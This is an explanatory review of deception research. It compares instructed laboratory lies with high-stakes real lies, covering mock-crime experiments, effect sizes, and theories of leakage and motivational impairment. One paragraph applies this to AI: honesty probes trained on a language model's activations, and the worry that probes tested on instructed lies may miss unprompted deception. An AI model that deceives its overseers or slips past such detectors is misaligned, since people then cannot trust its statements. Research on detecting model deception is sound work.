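# Sanctioned laboratory lies and high-stakes field lies in deception research

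## Sanctioned lies, high-stakes lies and how each is studied

Deception research is the branch of psychology that studies how people lie, how their behaviour changes when they do, and how well other people can tell. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which, for example, a researcher tells a student to take a banknote from a wallet and deny it to an interviewer, with a bonus of a few euros if the interviewer believes the denial. Police officers and judges, who could use the findings, might instead deal with a suspect who took money for his own reasons, denies it to a detective, and may lose his job or his liberty if the detective does not believe him.

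The student tells a sanctioned lie, one that the researcher requests or permits, whereas the suspect decides on his own to lie, which makes his lie unsanctioned. The stakes, meaning what a speaker gains if believed and loses if not, are also higher for the suspect.

Doubts about whether studies of students apply to suspects go back decades. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), an American report on human performance, warned that lying at an experimenter's request may differ in kind from unsanctioned lying. It added that laboratory liars have little experience of deception, gain nothing from the lie itself and do no obvious harm to the person they lie to. Its example of sanctioned deception was the conjuror, whose audience knows in advance that he means to fool them.

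Unlike the conjuror, who has the permission of the people he fools, the student has the experimenter's permission but still tries to mislead the interviewer, so the student's denial is a lie in the usual technical sense. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), Hartwig and Bond (2014) defined deception as any act meant to give another person a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. This definition includes a thief's false claim that he spent the afternoon at home but excludes the error of a witness who mixes up the day.

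### The mock-crime experiment

Psychologists call the student's situation a mock crime. Li, Song and colleagues (2024) ran a fairly typical one in China, described in *Nonverbal cues to deception*. Most such studies use students, but the 50 participants in this one were adults from outside the university. The researchers first randomly assigned 25 people to lie and 25 to tell the truth.

The truth-tellers then played poker with a man who worked for the researchers but posed as another participant. The game was interrupted three times: the experimenter came in to close the windows, the other player left for about a minute to take a phone call, and a woman came in to say that 200 RMB (about €25) was missing from her wallet. The liars instead followed the researchers' instructions to enter the room, take the 200 RMB from the wallet and hide it on their person. They then read a description of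 the poker game, including the interruptions, and the researchers told them to deny the theft and say they had been at the game.

Li and colleagues next promised everyone, liars and truth-tellers alike, an extra 20 RMB (about €2.50) for convincing an interviewer. Anyone who failed would have to write a detailed statement of what had happened. The interviewer was a law student in a police uniform who did not know which group each person was in, and so could not treat liars differently from the start. The interviewer said that money was missing, asked routine questions about name and age, and then asked for a full account of what had happened in the room. A camera recorded the answers, and the part the researchers analysed lasted about a minute on average.

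Two trained assistants who did not know the hypotheses then coded the recordings, counting or timing nine behaviours by fixed rules. These included blinks, head movements, seconds spent looking away from the interviewer, and "self-adaptors", such as scratching the head or grasping one's own wrist. Both assistants coded every recording so that the researchers could check whether they agreed. The researchers dropped hand and finger movements because the two counts matched poorly, and trunk movements because people hardly made any. They converted the rest to rates per minute because some people talked for longer than others.

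Finally, Li and colleagues compared lies with truths by testing whether the average rate of each behaviour differed between the groups, adjusting for gender and socioeconomic status. Liars showed more self-adaptors and looked away for longer. In a questionnaire after the interview, they also reported stronger emotion and more mental effort than truth-tellers.

In the same questionnaire, 84% of participants said they had made at least a moderate effort to convince the interviewer, but 82% thought it unlikely that they would have to write the statement, which suggests that the stakes felt low to most of them. At the end, the researchers told all the participants that they had succeeded and paid them the bonus.

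Other studies vary the incentive, the preparation or who gives the instruction. In *Police suspect interviews with autistic adults*, the incentive was entry into a draw for £50 in shopping vouchers, and participants had ten minutes to prepare a story after hearing that the police probably held some evidence against them. *Intrinsic motivation in a virtual reality mock crime affects participants' willingness to invest more effort in deceptive interviews* describes a simulation in which an avatar named Matt, presented as the participant's best friend, tells the participant to steal three items while he keeps watch, and later explains how to act under questioning. Because the researchers wrote Matt's lines, any lie that follows his instructions is still sanctioned.

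Laboratory studies can also use real police as interviewers. In *Does video recording alter the behavior of police during interrogation?* (2014), 61 investigators from a city police department inspected a staged crime scene and interrogated a mock suspect. The suspects' denials were still staged, however, because half of the suspects had been randomly assigned to commit the mock crime.

### What random assignment buys

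The main advantage of studying sanctioned lies is ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether a statement was a lie. Li and colleagues didn't have to infer from the interview that a participant was lying about the wallet, because they had sent that participant to take the money.

Ground truth is scarce in real cases, and the evidence used to establish it can be wrong. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) describes a 2000 murder in Michigan for which police arrested three teenagers. Two of them confessed, then withdrew their confessions, and spent more than six months in prison before the actual killer confessed. A researcher who had treated the first confessions as ground truth would have classified two honest denials as lies. Researchers can require stronger evidence than a confession, but then they can study only the cases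 that have such evidence, and these may not resemble the rest.

Random assignment also makes the groups comparable. Some people habitually fidget or avoid eye contact, and random assignment spreads them roughly evenly between liars and truth-tellers. A difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must then come from how the experiment treated them. Guilty and innocent suspects are not randomly assigned, so they may also differ in age, criminal record or familiarity with police stations, any of which could change how they behave in an interview whether or not they lie.

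But "something that the experiment did" includes more than lying. In the Chinese experiment, the truth-tellers were remembering a poker game, while the liars were reciting a page about one and had just taken money from a stranger's wallet. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of these differences and cannot isolate the act of lying. This is not an error in the design, because liars outside the laboratory often have false stories and guilty memories too.

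### Permission, stakes and self-selection

People who contrast "laboratory lies" with "field lies" usually have the student and the suspect in mind. These two differ in at least three ways: permission (who decides that there will be a lie), stakes, and self-selection (which people end up lying). In a mock crime, a random half of the participants lie, including some who are bad at it and would normally have owned up. Real suspects who expect to lie badly may confess or say nothing, so the lies a detective hears may come disproportionately from people who are confident in their lying.

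The three do not always occur together, as the cases in this table show. Only the mock crime in the top row comes from a study discussed above; the other cases are illustrations.

| Case | Who decides to lie | Stakes | Who ends up lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock-crime participant with a €2.50 bonus | Researcher | Small | A random half |
| Participant whom a researcher instructs to lie, with a month's wages as the reward for success | Researcher | Large | A random half |
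| Participant who may either lie or be honest, with the researcher's permission, for a small bonus | Participant, within the rules | Small | Those who choose to |
| Guest who praises a dull dinner | Guest | Trivial | Guests who prefer a lie to an awkward moment |
| Suspect who denies a real theft | Suspect | Job, liberty | Thieves who choose denial over confession or silence |

Researchers can't randomly assign people to tell unsanctioned lies, because a lie told on instruction is sanctioned. They can at most randomly assign the temptation to lie and see who gives in. Unsanctioned lies therefore always involve some self-selection, which studies of sanctioned lies can avoid.

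Hartwig and Bond sorted 144 samples of liars and truth-tellers by how strongly they wanted to succeed. In 86 samples they had no special motive beyond the experimenter's instruction, and in only 16 were they highly motivated. Hartwig and Bond report that all the lies in those 16 samples were spontaneous and came from the liar's natural setting, typically a criminal investigation. Most were attempts to cover up a crime, and a few were false allegations of sexual abuse. Comparing high with low motivation in this literature therefore also means comparing unsanctioned with sanctioned lies, and self-selected liars with mostly assigned ones. If the two sets of lies turn out equally easy to detect, that result can't show whether stakes make no difference or whether high stakes expose liars while self-selection removes the clumsy ones, so that the two effects cancel.

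A broader term for the worry is ecological validity, meaning how well a study's conditions represent those to which people apply its conclusions. A one-minute interview with €2.50 at stake is a poor representation of a murder interrogation but may represent a petty fib to a colleague quite well. An experiment's ecological validity therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn from it. Critics of laboratory work argue mainly from the forensic case, where conditions differ most from those in the laboratory.

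### Measuring the gap between lies and truths

A cue is a behaviour or feature of speech that occurs more or less often in lies than in truths. Looking away for longer was a cue in the Chinese experiment. Cues are only average differences, and many honest people also look away.

Researchers express the strength of a cue as an effect size, d, which is the mean for lies minus the mean for truths, divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals vary). Suppose liars touch their faces six times a minute on average and truth-tellers five times, with a standard deviation of two. Then d = (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5. Most real cues are weaker. Li and colleagues cite a median d of 0.10 from an earlier meta-analysis of 158 cues.

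A cue with d = 0.10 barely helps a judge tell lies from truths. Suppose the cue follows a bell curve of the same width in lies and in truths, half of all statements are lies, and the judge calls everything on one side of the midpoint between the two averages a lie. The judge will be right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For d = 0.10, this is 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

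Even published values of d may be too high. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, which used simulations to examine the research on cues, concluded that publication bias, small numbers of estimates and small samples may have greatly inflated many of these values. With 25 liars and 25 truth-tellers, for example, a simple comparison reaches the conventional threshold of statistical significance only if the observed d is at least about 0.57. If the true value is 0.10, every significant result overstates it more than fivefold, and significant results are the most likely to be published. The Chinese experiment's findings on self-adaptors and averted gaze therefore deserve some caution.

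Cues that are weak individually can still separate lies from truths when combined. Detectability is how well the best combination of cues does this, whether or not human judges can. Hartwig and Bond estimated it from the multiple correlation R, which measures how closely a weighted sum of cues tracks the actual difference between lies and truths (0 is no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their pooled R was 0.52. This overstates detectability because analysts chose the weights knowing which statements were lies, so the weights partly fit chance patterns in their samples. After correcting for this, Hartwig and Bond expected a correlation of 0.42 on new statements. The formula d = 2r/√(1 − r²) converts 0.42 to a d of 0.93, which gives about 68% correct with the midway line from the previous example.

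Human judges do much worse, at about 54% in the earlier meta-analysis that Hartwig and Bond cite. Masip and colleagues found a similar gap within one experiment. Using a mock crime, they interviewed guilty and innocent participants about an alibi, asking quick, specific questions such as the colour of an office door, and repeated the interview without warning a week later. Statistical classification was right about 70% of the time when based on the consistency of the answers and over 90% of the time when based on their accuracy, while the interviewers were right 54% of the time. Only someone who already knows the correct answers can use accuracy as a cue.

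The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, as Hartwig and Bond acknowledge. Fitting a statistical formula requires many statements from similar situations that are already known to be lies or truths, and an officer with one suspect has no such data. Lies in two settings can also be equally detectable but through different cues. A formula fitted to students might then fail on suspects, even though one fitted to suspects would work as well on them as the student formula does on students.

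The share of statements that are lies also affects how often a detector's flags are correct. Suppose a detector is right about 68% of the time on both lies and truths. If it judges 1,000 statements, 50 of which are lies, it will flag about 34 lies and 304 truths, so only about one flagged statement in ten will be a lie. In laboratory studies, usually half the statements are lies, but few settings outside the laboratory have a share close to that.

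The same question arises for AI because researchers test many honesty measures on language models they have instructed to lie. These measures are tests or detectors intended to show whether an AI system says what it internally represents as true. A detector that does well on instructed lies might still miss deception that the model was not instructed to produce, if the two arise differently inside the model.

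One such detector is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). A researcher might record the activations while a model reads thousands of pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", then fit a weighted sum that is high for the false sentences. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random lie above a random truth, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two truths score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUC is 0.75. Unlike the share of flagged statements that are lies, AUC does not depend on how common lies are. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, AUC equals Φ(d/√2), so Hartwig and Bond's estimate of human detectability corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74.

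## Theories of how stakes and permission change a liar's behaviour

Most theories of deception hold that lying changes what people feel, how hard they think or what they try to control, and that these changes produce cues in how they speak and move. According to a chapter on deception from the National Academies Press, these theories rest on the assumption that a person who knowingly lies enters a different psychological state from the one they are in when telling the truth. The theories differ on what that state consists of, and therefore on whether higher stakes, or a researcher's permission to lie, would change how much liars' behaviour differs from that of truth-tellers.

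### Leakage and the emotions of lying

The idea that strong emotion escapes a liar's control goes back to Darwin, as Hartwig and Bond note. In *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*, Ekman and Friesen (1969) developed a theory of which parts of the body give a liar away.

One theory of how liars give themselves away starts with feedback. People comment on each other's facial expressions, so everyone gets years of practice at controlling them, but hardly anyone comments on feet. A liar therefore works hard to control the face and neglects the hands and legs, and may smile pleasantly while tearing at a fingernail. The face can also reveal a lie, because its muscles move so fast that an expression may start before the liar notices and suppresses it.

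Ekman and Friesen used "leakage" for behaviour that reveals the hidden information, and "deception clue" for behaviour that reveals only that the person is hiding something. If a depressed patient claims to feel well so that a hospital will release her, a flash of sadness is leakage, while a smile that lasts too long is a deception clue.

Ekman and Friesen's 1969 theory covered only lies in which at least one party had something important at stake, which excluded white lies and deception in casual games. Their example of the hardest lie was a murderer testifying that he is innocent while on trial for his life. He and the jurors are both thinking about deception, and they want opposite outcomes. The jurors can concentrate on him, while he has to manage his own performance and watch them for signs of disbelief. Only studies with real stakes can therefore test the theory, and weak cues in trivial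 lies don't count against it.

A patient who hides despair may leak that emotion, but a thief who falsely says he was at home may have no emotion to hide. To explain how lies like the thief's could also show, Ekman (1988), in *Lying and Nonverbal Behavior*, added emotions about the lying itself. Even a lie about plain facts can arouse fear of being caught, guilt about lying, or "duping delight", the pleasure of fooling someone. Any of these emotions can change the liar's face, voice or body and so reveal the lie.

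Stakes affect liars mainly through fear. According to Ekman's *Telling Lies* (1992), the greater the stakes, the greater the fear of being caught. Fear should be greater still if the liar faces a punishment and not just the loss of a reward, if the listener is suspicious and has a reputation for being hard to fool, or if the liar has had little practice. In one of Ekman's examples, a husband hiding his fourteenth affair won't worry much, because he knows he can get away with it. Stakes also depend on the person. A poker player with only pennies in the pot may still care a great deal about winning if the opponent is a rival in love. A researcher who offers €2.50 therefore can't tell from the amount how much the participant cares.

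The leakage hypothesis assumes that higher stakes produce stronger emotion, which produces more cues and makes lies easier to detect. Ekman was more guarded, calling high stakes a "two-edged sword" because they frighten liars but also motivate them to make a determined effort not to be caught. The hypothesis gives a clear prediction only if the fear increases more than the effort. It also leaves out many cues that do not come from emotion. Ekman thought that lies fail most often because the liar has not prepared, and a liar who meets an unexpected question may pause, look away and stumble because he is thinking.

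Duping delight is less closely tied to stakes. Ekman expected it to be strongest when the listener is hard to fool, when the lie is difficult, or when other people know about the lie and admire it. He recalled a fellow student who stole large art books from the university bookshop, then lingered at the till with them under his arm and dared the clerks to question him. His visible delight helped to give him away, and almost five hundred stolen books turned up in his room. Ekman admitted that no scientist had verified that some people are especially prone to duping delight. If duping delight does matter, a laboratory lie might produce it as readily as a field lie, since the experimenter is an audience who knows about the lie.

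### What permission removes

Ekman's *Telling Lies* separates guilt about lying from guilt about whatever the lie conceals. Ekman expected guilt about lying to be greatest when the lie is unauthorised and selfish, and the person being deceived is trusting and shares the liar's values. He expected it to be least when a social norm or institution authorises the lie. Poker players, for example, don't feel guilty about bluffing, and a priest's vows require him to conceal a criminal's confession from the police.

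A participant who lies on a researcher's instruction breaks no rule and so feels little guilt. Ekman's account therefore predicts that sanctioned lies will lack the cues that come from guilt, even when the stakes are high.

Permission does not reduce fear as it does guilt, and Ekman thought that it usually raises the stakes. His own experiment combined permission with high stakes. Student nurses watched films of severe burns and an amputation while trying to convince an interviewer, who could not see the screen, that they were watching something pleasant. For comparison, they also described a pleasant film honestly. The researchers told them that nurses need to hide their distress from patients, and that success in the experiment was likely to predict success in nursing. Ekman reasoned that because concealment was part of the job, the students would feel little guilt but would be afraid of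 failing.

He concluded that guilt and fear often move in opposite directions. Someone who deceives a trusting friend may feel very guilty but have little fear of being caught.

When the students lied, their voices rose in pitch, they made fewer gestures to illustrate their words, and more of their smiles contained traces of negative emotion. Facial measures and pitch together classified 84% of the interviews correctly. But Ekman rarely found fear in those smiles. He mostly saw disgust or contempt, which such films also produce in viewers who are not hiding anything. The smiles therefore support the 1969 claim that a concealed emotion can leak, but give little support to the later claim that high stakes create a fear which then leaks. Leg movements and self-touching, which fear might be expected to increase, became less frequent during the lies, and Ekman attributed this to the students'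 effort.

The experiment also paired every lie with a gruesome film and every truth with a pleasant one, so the films might have produced some of the differences. Ekman argued that the films did not explain the smiles, because people who watched the same or similar gruesome films without being told to conceal their feelings did not smile in this way.

People who lie without permission do not always feel guilty. When Ekman advised officials who wanted to catch assassins, he could not rely on signs of guilt, because assassins are unlikely to feel guilty about what they plan. He thought that professional criminals also feel no guilt about deceiving outsiders. If sanctioned lies differ from unsanctioned ones mainly in guilt, the difference should be clearest in lies to family, friends and colleagues, and may be small in some of the police cases that critics of laboratory research care about most.

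Permission may also spare the liar some thinking. In *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling?*, Burgoon (2015) writes that before inventing a story, a liar must decide whether to deceive at all, which kinds of deception their moral code allows, and how likely each is to succeed. A researcher's instruction settles the first decision and probably eases the second. Burgoon also expects lies to involve less emotion when they concern trivial matters, carry no risk, and are told at an investigator's request.

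However, she doubts that choice changes everything. In a brain-imaging experiment she describes, participants could comply with or defy a request to reveal embarrassing secrets. Lying still activated part of the prefrontal cortex that helps suppress unwanted responses. Some of the extra work of lying may therefore occur whether or not the liar was asked to lie.

### Effort, thought and the wish to look honest

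Emotion was only one of four factors in the theory that Miron Zuckerman, Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal published in 1981. The others were general arousal, mental effort and attempted control. Each factor has its own route to behaviour:

- Arousal can raise the pitch of the voice and increase blinking.
- Guilt or anxiety can make a liar fidget or avoid the listener's eyes.
- The mental effort of keeping a story consistent can slow answers and reduce gestures.
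- Attempted control can make behaviour look rehearsed, or leave a cheerful face at odds with a flat voice.

Higher stakes should increase both arousal and attempted control. Arousal tends to make people restless, while control tends to keep them still, so the theory makes no single prediction about cues such as fidgeting. It can explain both why the student nurses moved less when they lied and why the liars in Li and colleagues' mock crime touched themselves more, which makes it hard to refute with one experiment.

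DePaulo later treated lying as a form of self-presentation, or managing the impression one makes. Truth-tellers do this too, as when an honest job applicant tries to look sincere. DePaulo and her colleagues developed the idea in their 2003 meta-analysis of 158 cues to deception. They argued that because liars are claiming something they don't believe, they may speak with less conviction, give less detail and seem more deliberate. People tell small lies often and feel little guilt about them, so everyday lies should produce only faint cues. The cues should be stronger when the lie hides a transgression or when failure would damage the image the liar wants to present.

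Higher stakes do not necessarily make a liar perform worse. DePaulo (1992), in *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation*, counted motivation and confidence among many factors that can help or undermine a nonverbal performance.

Motivational impairment is a narrower claim, also from DePaulo's research, that liars who badly want to be believed look stiff because they try to control movements and expressions that are normally automatic. The extra effort may still improve their words. *Telling Lies* points out that speakers can rehearse words and hear themselves say them, but most people have little sense of what their faces are showing.

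Leakage and motivational impairment theories both predict that a strongly motivated liar will be easier to catch on video. In leakage theory, the liar's emotions show despite attempts to control them. In motivational impairment theory, the attempt at control makes the liar's delivery stiff, so even a liar who feels no guilt or fear might look unnatural. The theories also make different predictions about transcripts. A transcript removes the stiff delivery, so motivational impairment theory predicts that a motivated liar's lies will be no easier to detect in a transcript than an unmotivated liar's, and perhaps harder. Experiments that vary the incentive have tested this prediction, with mixed results.

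All these accounts can treat the liar as a performer for an audience. David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory treats lying as a conversation in which the liar watches the listener and adjusts, so a liar who sees a frown might add a detail or change the subject. Burgoon describes this behaviour as strategic yet largely automatic, like taking turns in ordinary conversation.

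The strength of a cue should therefore change during a conversation. Burgoon cites research in which liars found dialogue harder than monologue at first, but it became easier as they shared the talking with their partner and responded to feedback. A one-minute laboratory interview might record little except the awkward opening. A long police interview would give a liar time to settle, although difficult questions could unsettle him again.

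Burgoon expects motivation to help with well-practised behaviour and interfere with unfamiliar behaviour, until emotion becomes so strong that it impairs both. Higher stakes could then improve a practised liar's performance and worsen a novice's, so an average across both might show no effect.

### When truth-tellers are frightened too

High stakes affect honest people as well. An innocent suspect faces much the same stakes as a guilty one, so he also has reason to be afraid and to try hard to be believed. Ekman called the mistake of treating fear as a sign of lying "Othello's error", after Shakespeare's character, who takes his innocent wife's distress as proof of her guilt.

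Polygraph operators have long faced this problem, because the machine records signs of emotion, not lies. *Telling Lies* describes a common solution. Before the test, the operator asks the suspect to pick a playing card and then shows that the machine can identify it, sometimes using a marked deck to make sure. The demonstration should make a guilty suspect more afraid, because he now expects to be caught, and should reassure an innocent one. Leakage requires fear to depend on whether the person is lying. Raising the stakes alone does not create this difference, and the card trick doesn't always create it, because some innocent people remain afraid and some criminals don't believe in the machine.

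Context overshadowing, an idea linked to the psychologist Aldert Vrij's 2006 work, is the claim that a tense setting affects how both liars and truth-tellers behave without changing the difference between them. Hartwig and Bond similarly argue that if both groups look more deceptive under pressure, the pressure need not make them easier to tell apart.

The dispute therefore concerns both the average level of a cue across everyone in the setting, honest or not, and the gap in that level between liars and truth-tellers, which determines how useful the cue is.

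| Theory | Average level of a cue as stakes rise | Gap between liars and truth-tellers as stakes rise |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Signs of emotion increase, mainly in liars | Widens |
| Four factors | Signs of arousal increase, but control may suppress movement | Depends on which factor is strongest |
| Self-presentation | Both groups work harder to look sincere | Widens most for transgressions and threats to the liar's self-image |
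| Motivational impairment | Liars' delivery becomes stiffer | Widens in nonverbal behaviour; stays the same or narrows in wording |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Depends on skill, listener and length of conversation | Can widen or narrow, and changes during the conversation |
| Context overshadowing | Rises in both groups | Stays the same |

The two quantities need separate treatment, as an invented example shows. Suppose observers rate people on a nervousness scale, and the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8. At low stakes, truth-tellers average 10 and liars 12, so d = (12 − 10)/8 = 0.25. An interviewer who has worked only with low-stakes cases flags anyone who scores above 14. That cutoff, half a standard deviation above the truth-tellers' average, flags 31% of truth-tellers and 40% of liars.

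Now suppose high stakes add 6 points to everyone's score, as context overshadowing predicts. The effect size stays at 0.25, but the same cutoff flags 60% of truth-tellers and 69% of liars. If the purest form of leakage theory is right, only the liars become more nervous, so their average rises to 18 while the truth-tellers' average stays at 10.

| Setting | Average for truths | Average for lies | d | Truths flagged | Lies flagged |
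|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 10 | 12 | 0.25 | 31% | 40% |
| High stakes, context overshadowing | 16 | 18 | 0.25 | 60% | 69% |
| High stakes, pure leakage | 10 | 18 | 1.00 | 31% | 69% |

With equal numbers of lies and truths, the interviewer is right about 55% of the time both at low stakes and under context overshadowing. Under context overshadowing, however, the interviewer misses fewer liars but wrongly flags almost twice as many honest people. An effect size measured on students could therefore hold for suspects even though a cutoff chosen for students would be unfair to suspects. Under pure leakage, accuracy rises to 69% and the interviewer wrongly flags no more honest people than at low stakes.

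Both theories may be partly right. If high stakes raised the average for truth-tellers to 14 and for liars to 18, d would double to 0.50, which would support leakage, but the cutoff would flag half of all honest people.

Ekman found that the student nurses varied markedly in how well they could hide their feelings, and he thought that some people are especially afraid of being caught. If high stakes frighten some people much more than others, scores will spread out. If the average gap stayed at 2 points while the standard deviation rose to 10, d would be only 0.20, and lies would be slightly harder to detect. Leakage makes lies more detectable only if the gap grows faster than the spread.

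Liars average 18 in both high-stakes rows of the table, and the cutoff flags 69% of them in both. Recordings of guilty suspects who look terrified therefore fit context overshadowing and leakage equally well. To tell the two theories apart, a researcher also needs recordings of honest people under comparable pressure.

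## Experiments that raise the stakes for the liar

Researchers can record liars and honest people under the same pressure by assigning it at random. They tell some senders (the people in a study who lie or tell the truth) that a lot depends on being believed, tell others that little does, and ask both groups for lies and truths. Judges try to work out which statements are lies. A difference between the groups can't come from self-selection, because chance decides who is under pressure, or from permission, because all the lies are sanctioned.

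Strictly speaking, these experiments vary motivation, meaning how much a sender wants to be believed. Researchers can raise it by paying senders who succeed, but many have used cheaper methods, such as adding an audience or telling senders that good liars do well in life.

### Motivated lies on paper and on video

Hartwig and Bond name a 1981 study by Krauss as one of the earliest to vary motivation experimentally. Krauss's more motivated senders were less convincing to observers than the less motivated ones. This result fits both leakage and motivational impairment, but it doesn't show whether the senders' words or their delivery made them less convincing.

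*The Motivational Enhancement Effect* (Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha, 2005) describes a 1983 experiment by DePaulo, Lanier and Davis in which some judges had only verbatim transcripts of what the senders had said, while others also had sound and pictures. Compared with less motivated liars, highly motivated liars fooled the transcript readers more often and the judges who could see and hear them less often.

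The experiments by DePaulo's group put mild pressure on senders. According to *Hiding and Detecting Deception*, the National Academies Press chapter, a panel of peers monitored the highly motivated senders, while the others were to play a "little" game. Highly motivated senders who failed to deceive risked some embarrassment in front of fellow students.

Statisticians call this kind of result an interaction because the effect of motivation depends on the channel, meaning the words, sound or pictures that judges receive.

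| What judges receive | Unmotivated lies caught | Motivated lies caught | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 54% | 48% | −6 points |
| Video with sound | 50% | 56% | +6 points |
| Average | 52% | 52% | 0 |

Motivation helps the liar with people who read the transcript and hurts with people who watch the video, although the bottom row alone shows no effect. The transcript and video record the same performance, so something that the transcript leaves out must be responsible for the difference.

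DePaulo, Lanier and Davis suggested two reasons. Words may be easier to control than the voice and body, or the senders may have focused so much on their words that they neglected everything else. In the second case, a motivated liar could improve by practising the delivery. The chapter adds that the highly motivated liars in these experiments moved less, looked more rigid and seemed more negative. They may have kept still because they thought it would reveal nothing.

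In *Telling ingratiating lies* (1985), DePaulo, Stone and Lassiter varied senders' motivation by varying whom they talked to, on the assumption that senders would care more about the impression they made on someone attractive or of the opposite sex. Each sender discussed four controversial issues with another person. The sender sincerely agreed on one, sincerely disagreed on another, falsely agreed on a third (an ingratiating lie) and falsely disagreed on the fourth. Separate groups of judges rated the sincerity of each message from a transcript, sound alone, silent video, or video with sound.

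Judges detected lies to the opposite sex more easily than lies to the same sex, and the difference was clearest in the three channels with nonverbal cues. They also detected ingratiating lies more easily than false disagreement, especially when the listener was attractive. The visual channels helped most in this second comparison.

But judges also found senders less sincere when the senders were talking to attractive people, whether they were lying or telling the truth, as context overshadowing predicts. The experiment therefore supports a wider gap between lies and truths in some comparisons and a general loss of credibility in another. Motivation may not have caused either result, since someone facing an attractive stranger may be shy or flustered without caring much whether a lie about politics succeeds.

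Hartwig and Bond cite a 1988 study by DePaulo, Kirkendol, Tang and O'Brien as further support for the idea that motivation hurts nonverbal performance in particular.

### A small average effect

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 20 studies that manipulated senders' motivation, which yielded 42 comparisons of how well judges told lies from truths. Judges did better when senders were motivated (average d = 0.17, 95% CI about 0.12 to 0.22).

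Here d is the difference in accuracy divided by a standard deviation, so it does not directly give a percentage. Another result from the same meta-analysis allows a rough conversion. When judges had seen the sender before, their accuracy rose from 52.3% to 55.9%, which Bond and DePaulo report as a d of 0.24. At the same rate, a d of 0.17 corresponds to about 2.6 percentage points, so stakes of the size used in these experiments might raise a judge's accuracy from 53% to between 55% and 56%.

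The interval is probably too narrow, because several of the 42 comparisons came from the same study and were not fully independent. The average also combines all channels. If transcripts favour the motivated liar, including them would lower the average, and the effect for video with sound could be larger.

Other results in the meta-analysis make it doubtful that liars give themselves away mainly through nonverbal behaviour. If they did, silent video should have been one of the best channels for judges. But in experiments that varied the channel, judges did worse with silent video than with transcripts (d = −0.28), and they did not do significantly better with video and sound than with a transcript. Most of the sender samples in this literature had no special motivation, however, so nonverbal cues could still matter more when liars are under pressure.

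### Burgoon and Floyd's challenge

Burgoon and Floyd (2000), in *Testing for the motivation impairment effect during deceptive and truthful interaction*, doubted that the earlier experiments had measured impairment. Most researchers had not run a manipulation check to test whether senders in the high-motivation group cared more than the others. They took the predicted result as proof that the manipulation had worked, which is circular. They also inferred the quality of a liar's performance from the judges' accuracy, but accuracy can also depend on the judges themselves, such as how much weight they give to a face that doesn't match the words.

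Burgoon and Floyd therefore measured motivation and performance directly. They analysed 64 student senders, half of whom talked to a friend or acquaintance and half to a stranger. The pairs discussed topics such as a recent mistake or the most unpleasant job they had ever done, and colour-coded cards signalled when the sender should lie. Senders could use any kind of deception, including evasion and omission. Their partners knew nothing about the deception and had instructions to keep the conversation flowing.

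Before the conversation, senders rated how much they wanted to deceive their partner successfully, get on well with them, and avoid nervousness or embarrassment. After watching a recording of the conversation, they rated how closely they had monitored the partner's reactions. The partner and three trained coders then rated how the sender had come across.

Overall, the more motivated senders did as well as the others or better. Across lies and truths combined, senders who had monitored their partner more closely looked more involved (correlations of 0.22 and 0.32 for the two topics analysed) and made a better impression (0.30 and 0.24). Senders who cared more about the relationship were trusted more. Burgoon and Floyd concluded that motivation usually improves both verbal and nonverbal behaviour and that its effects are not specific to lying.

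The exception was the wish to avoid nervousness. Senders who rated this as important seemed less pleasant to the coders, whether or not they were lying. When these senders began with lies, their partners caught the lies more readily but also tended to rate their later truths as less honest. The senders' fear of looking nervous thus made partners more suspicious in general, which would lead them to catch more liars but also to doubt more honest people.

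This evidence is weaker than the critique that prompted it. Most of the favourable results for lies came from the monitoring ratings, which senders gave after watching themselves on video. Senders who saw themselves perform smoothly may have concluded that they had been paying attention. The most direct measure, the wish to deceive successfully, had no significant correlation with nonverbal performance when Burgoon and Floyd combined lies and truths. They also calculated about 200 correlations, of which about ten would pass their significance threshold by chance. More than ten did, but any single one deserves little weight.

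The study also included hardly any senders who didn't care about succeeding. Those talking to strangers rated the importance of deceiving successfully at 8.0 out of 10, and those talking to friends rated it at 9.1. If impairment appears when a person goes from indifference to strong motivation, comparing these two groups may miss it.

Both sides might be right if motivation comes in different kinds. A liar who wants to please a friend may become warmer and more attentive, while one who dreads looking nervous may freeze. A panel of judging peers seems more likely to produce dread, and a chat with a friend to produce warmth. DePaulo, Lanier and Davis also recorded senders in a fixed interview, whereas Burgoon and Floyd's senders could watch a partner's reactions and adjust. Many of these senders had also discussed two topics honestly, which gave them time to settle down before they had to lie.

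Researchers could test these explanations by randomly assigning both the kind of pressure and the format. They would ask senders separately about effort and fear, and give judges transcripts and videos of the same lies and truths. If the kind of motivation matters more, fear should predict stiff delivery in both conversations and interviews. If format matters more, frightened senders should become less stiff once they can respond to a partner.

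### Conversations face to face and in text

Woodworth and colleagues ran part of that experiment. They randomly paired 148 students with strangers and had each pair discuss much the same topics as in Burgoon and Floyd's study, either face to face or by typed chat. The sender in each pair lied on two topics and told the truth on two. The researchers falsely told half of the senders that lying well predicts success in friendships and in jobs such as consulting. They also told them that it was important to make their partner believe them. They told the other senders only which topics to lie about.

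Face to face, receivers rated motivated senders' lies as significantly less truthful than their truths, but saw no reliable difference between unmotivated senders' lies and truths. In typed chat, only the unmotivated senders' lies seemed less truthful than their truths. This looks like the interaction DePaulo's group had found, now in live conversation. The statistical support is modest, though. The paper reports the three-way interaction as p < 0.01, but the F statistic it gives (F = 4.23 with 1 and 66 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p of about 0.04.

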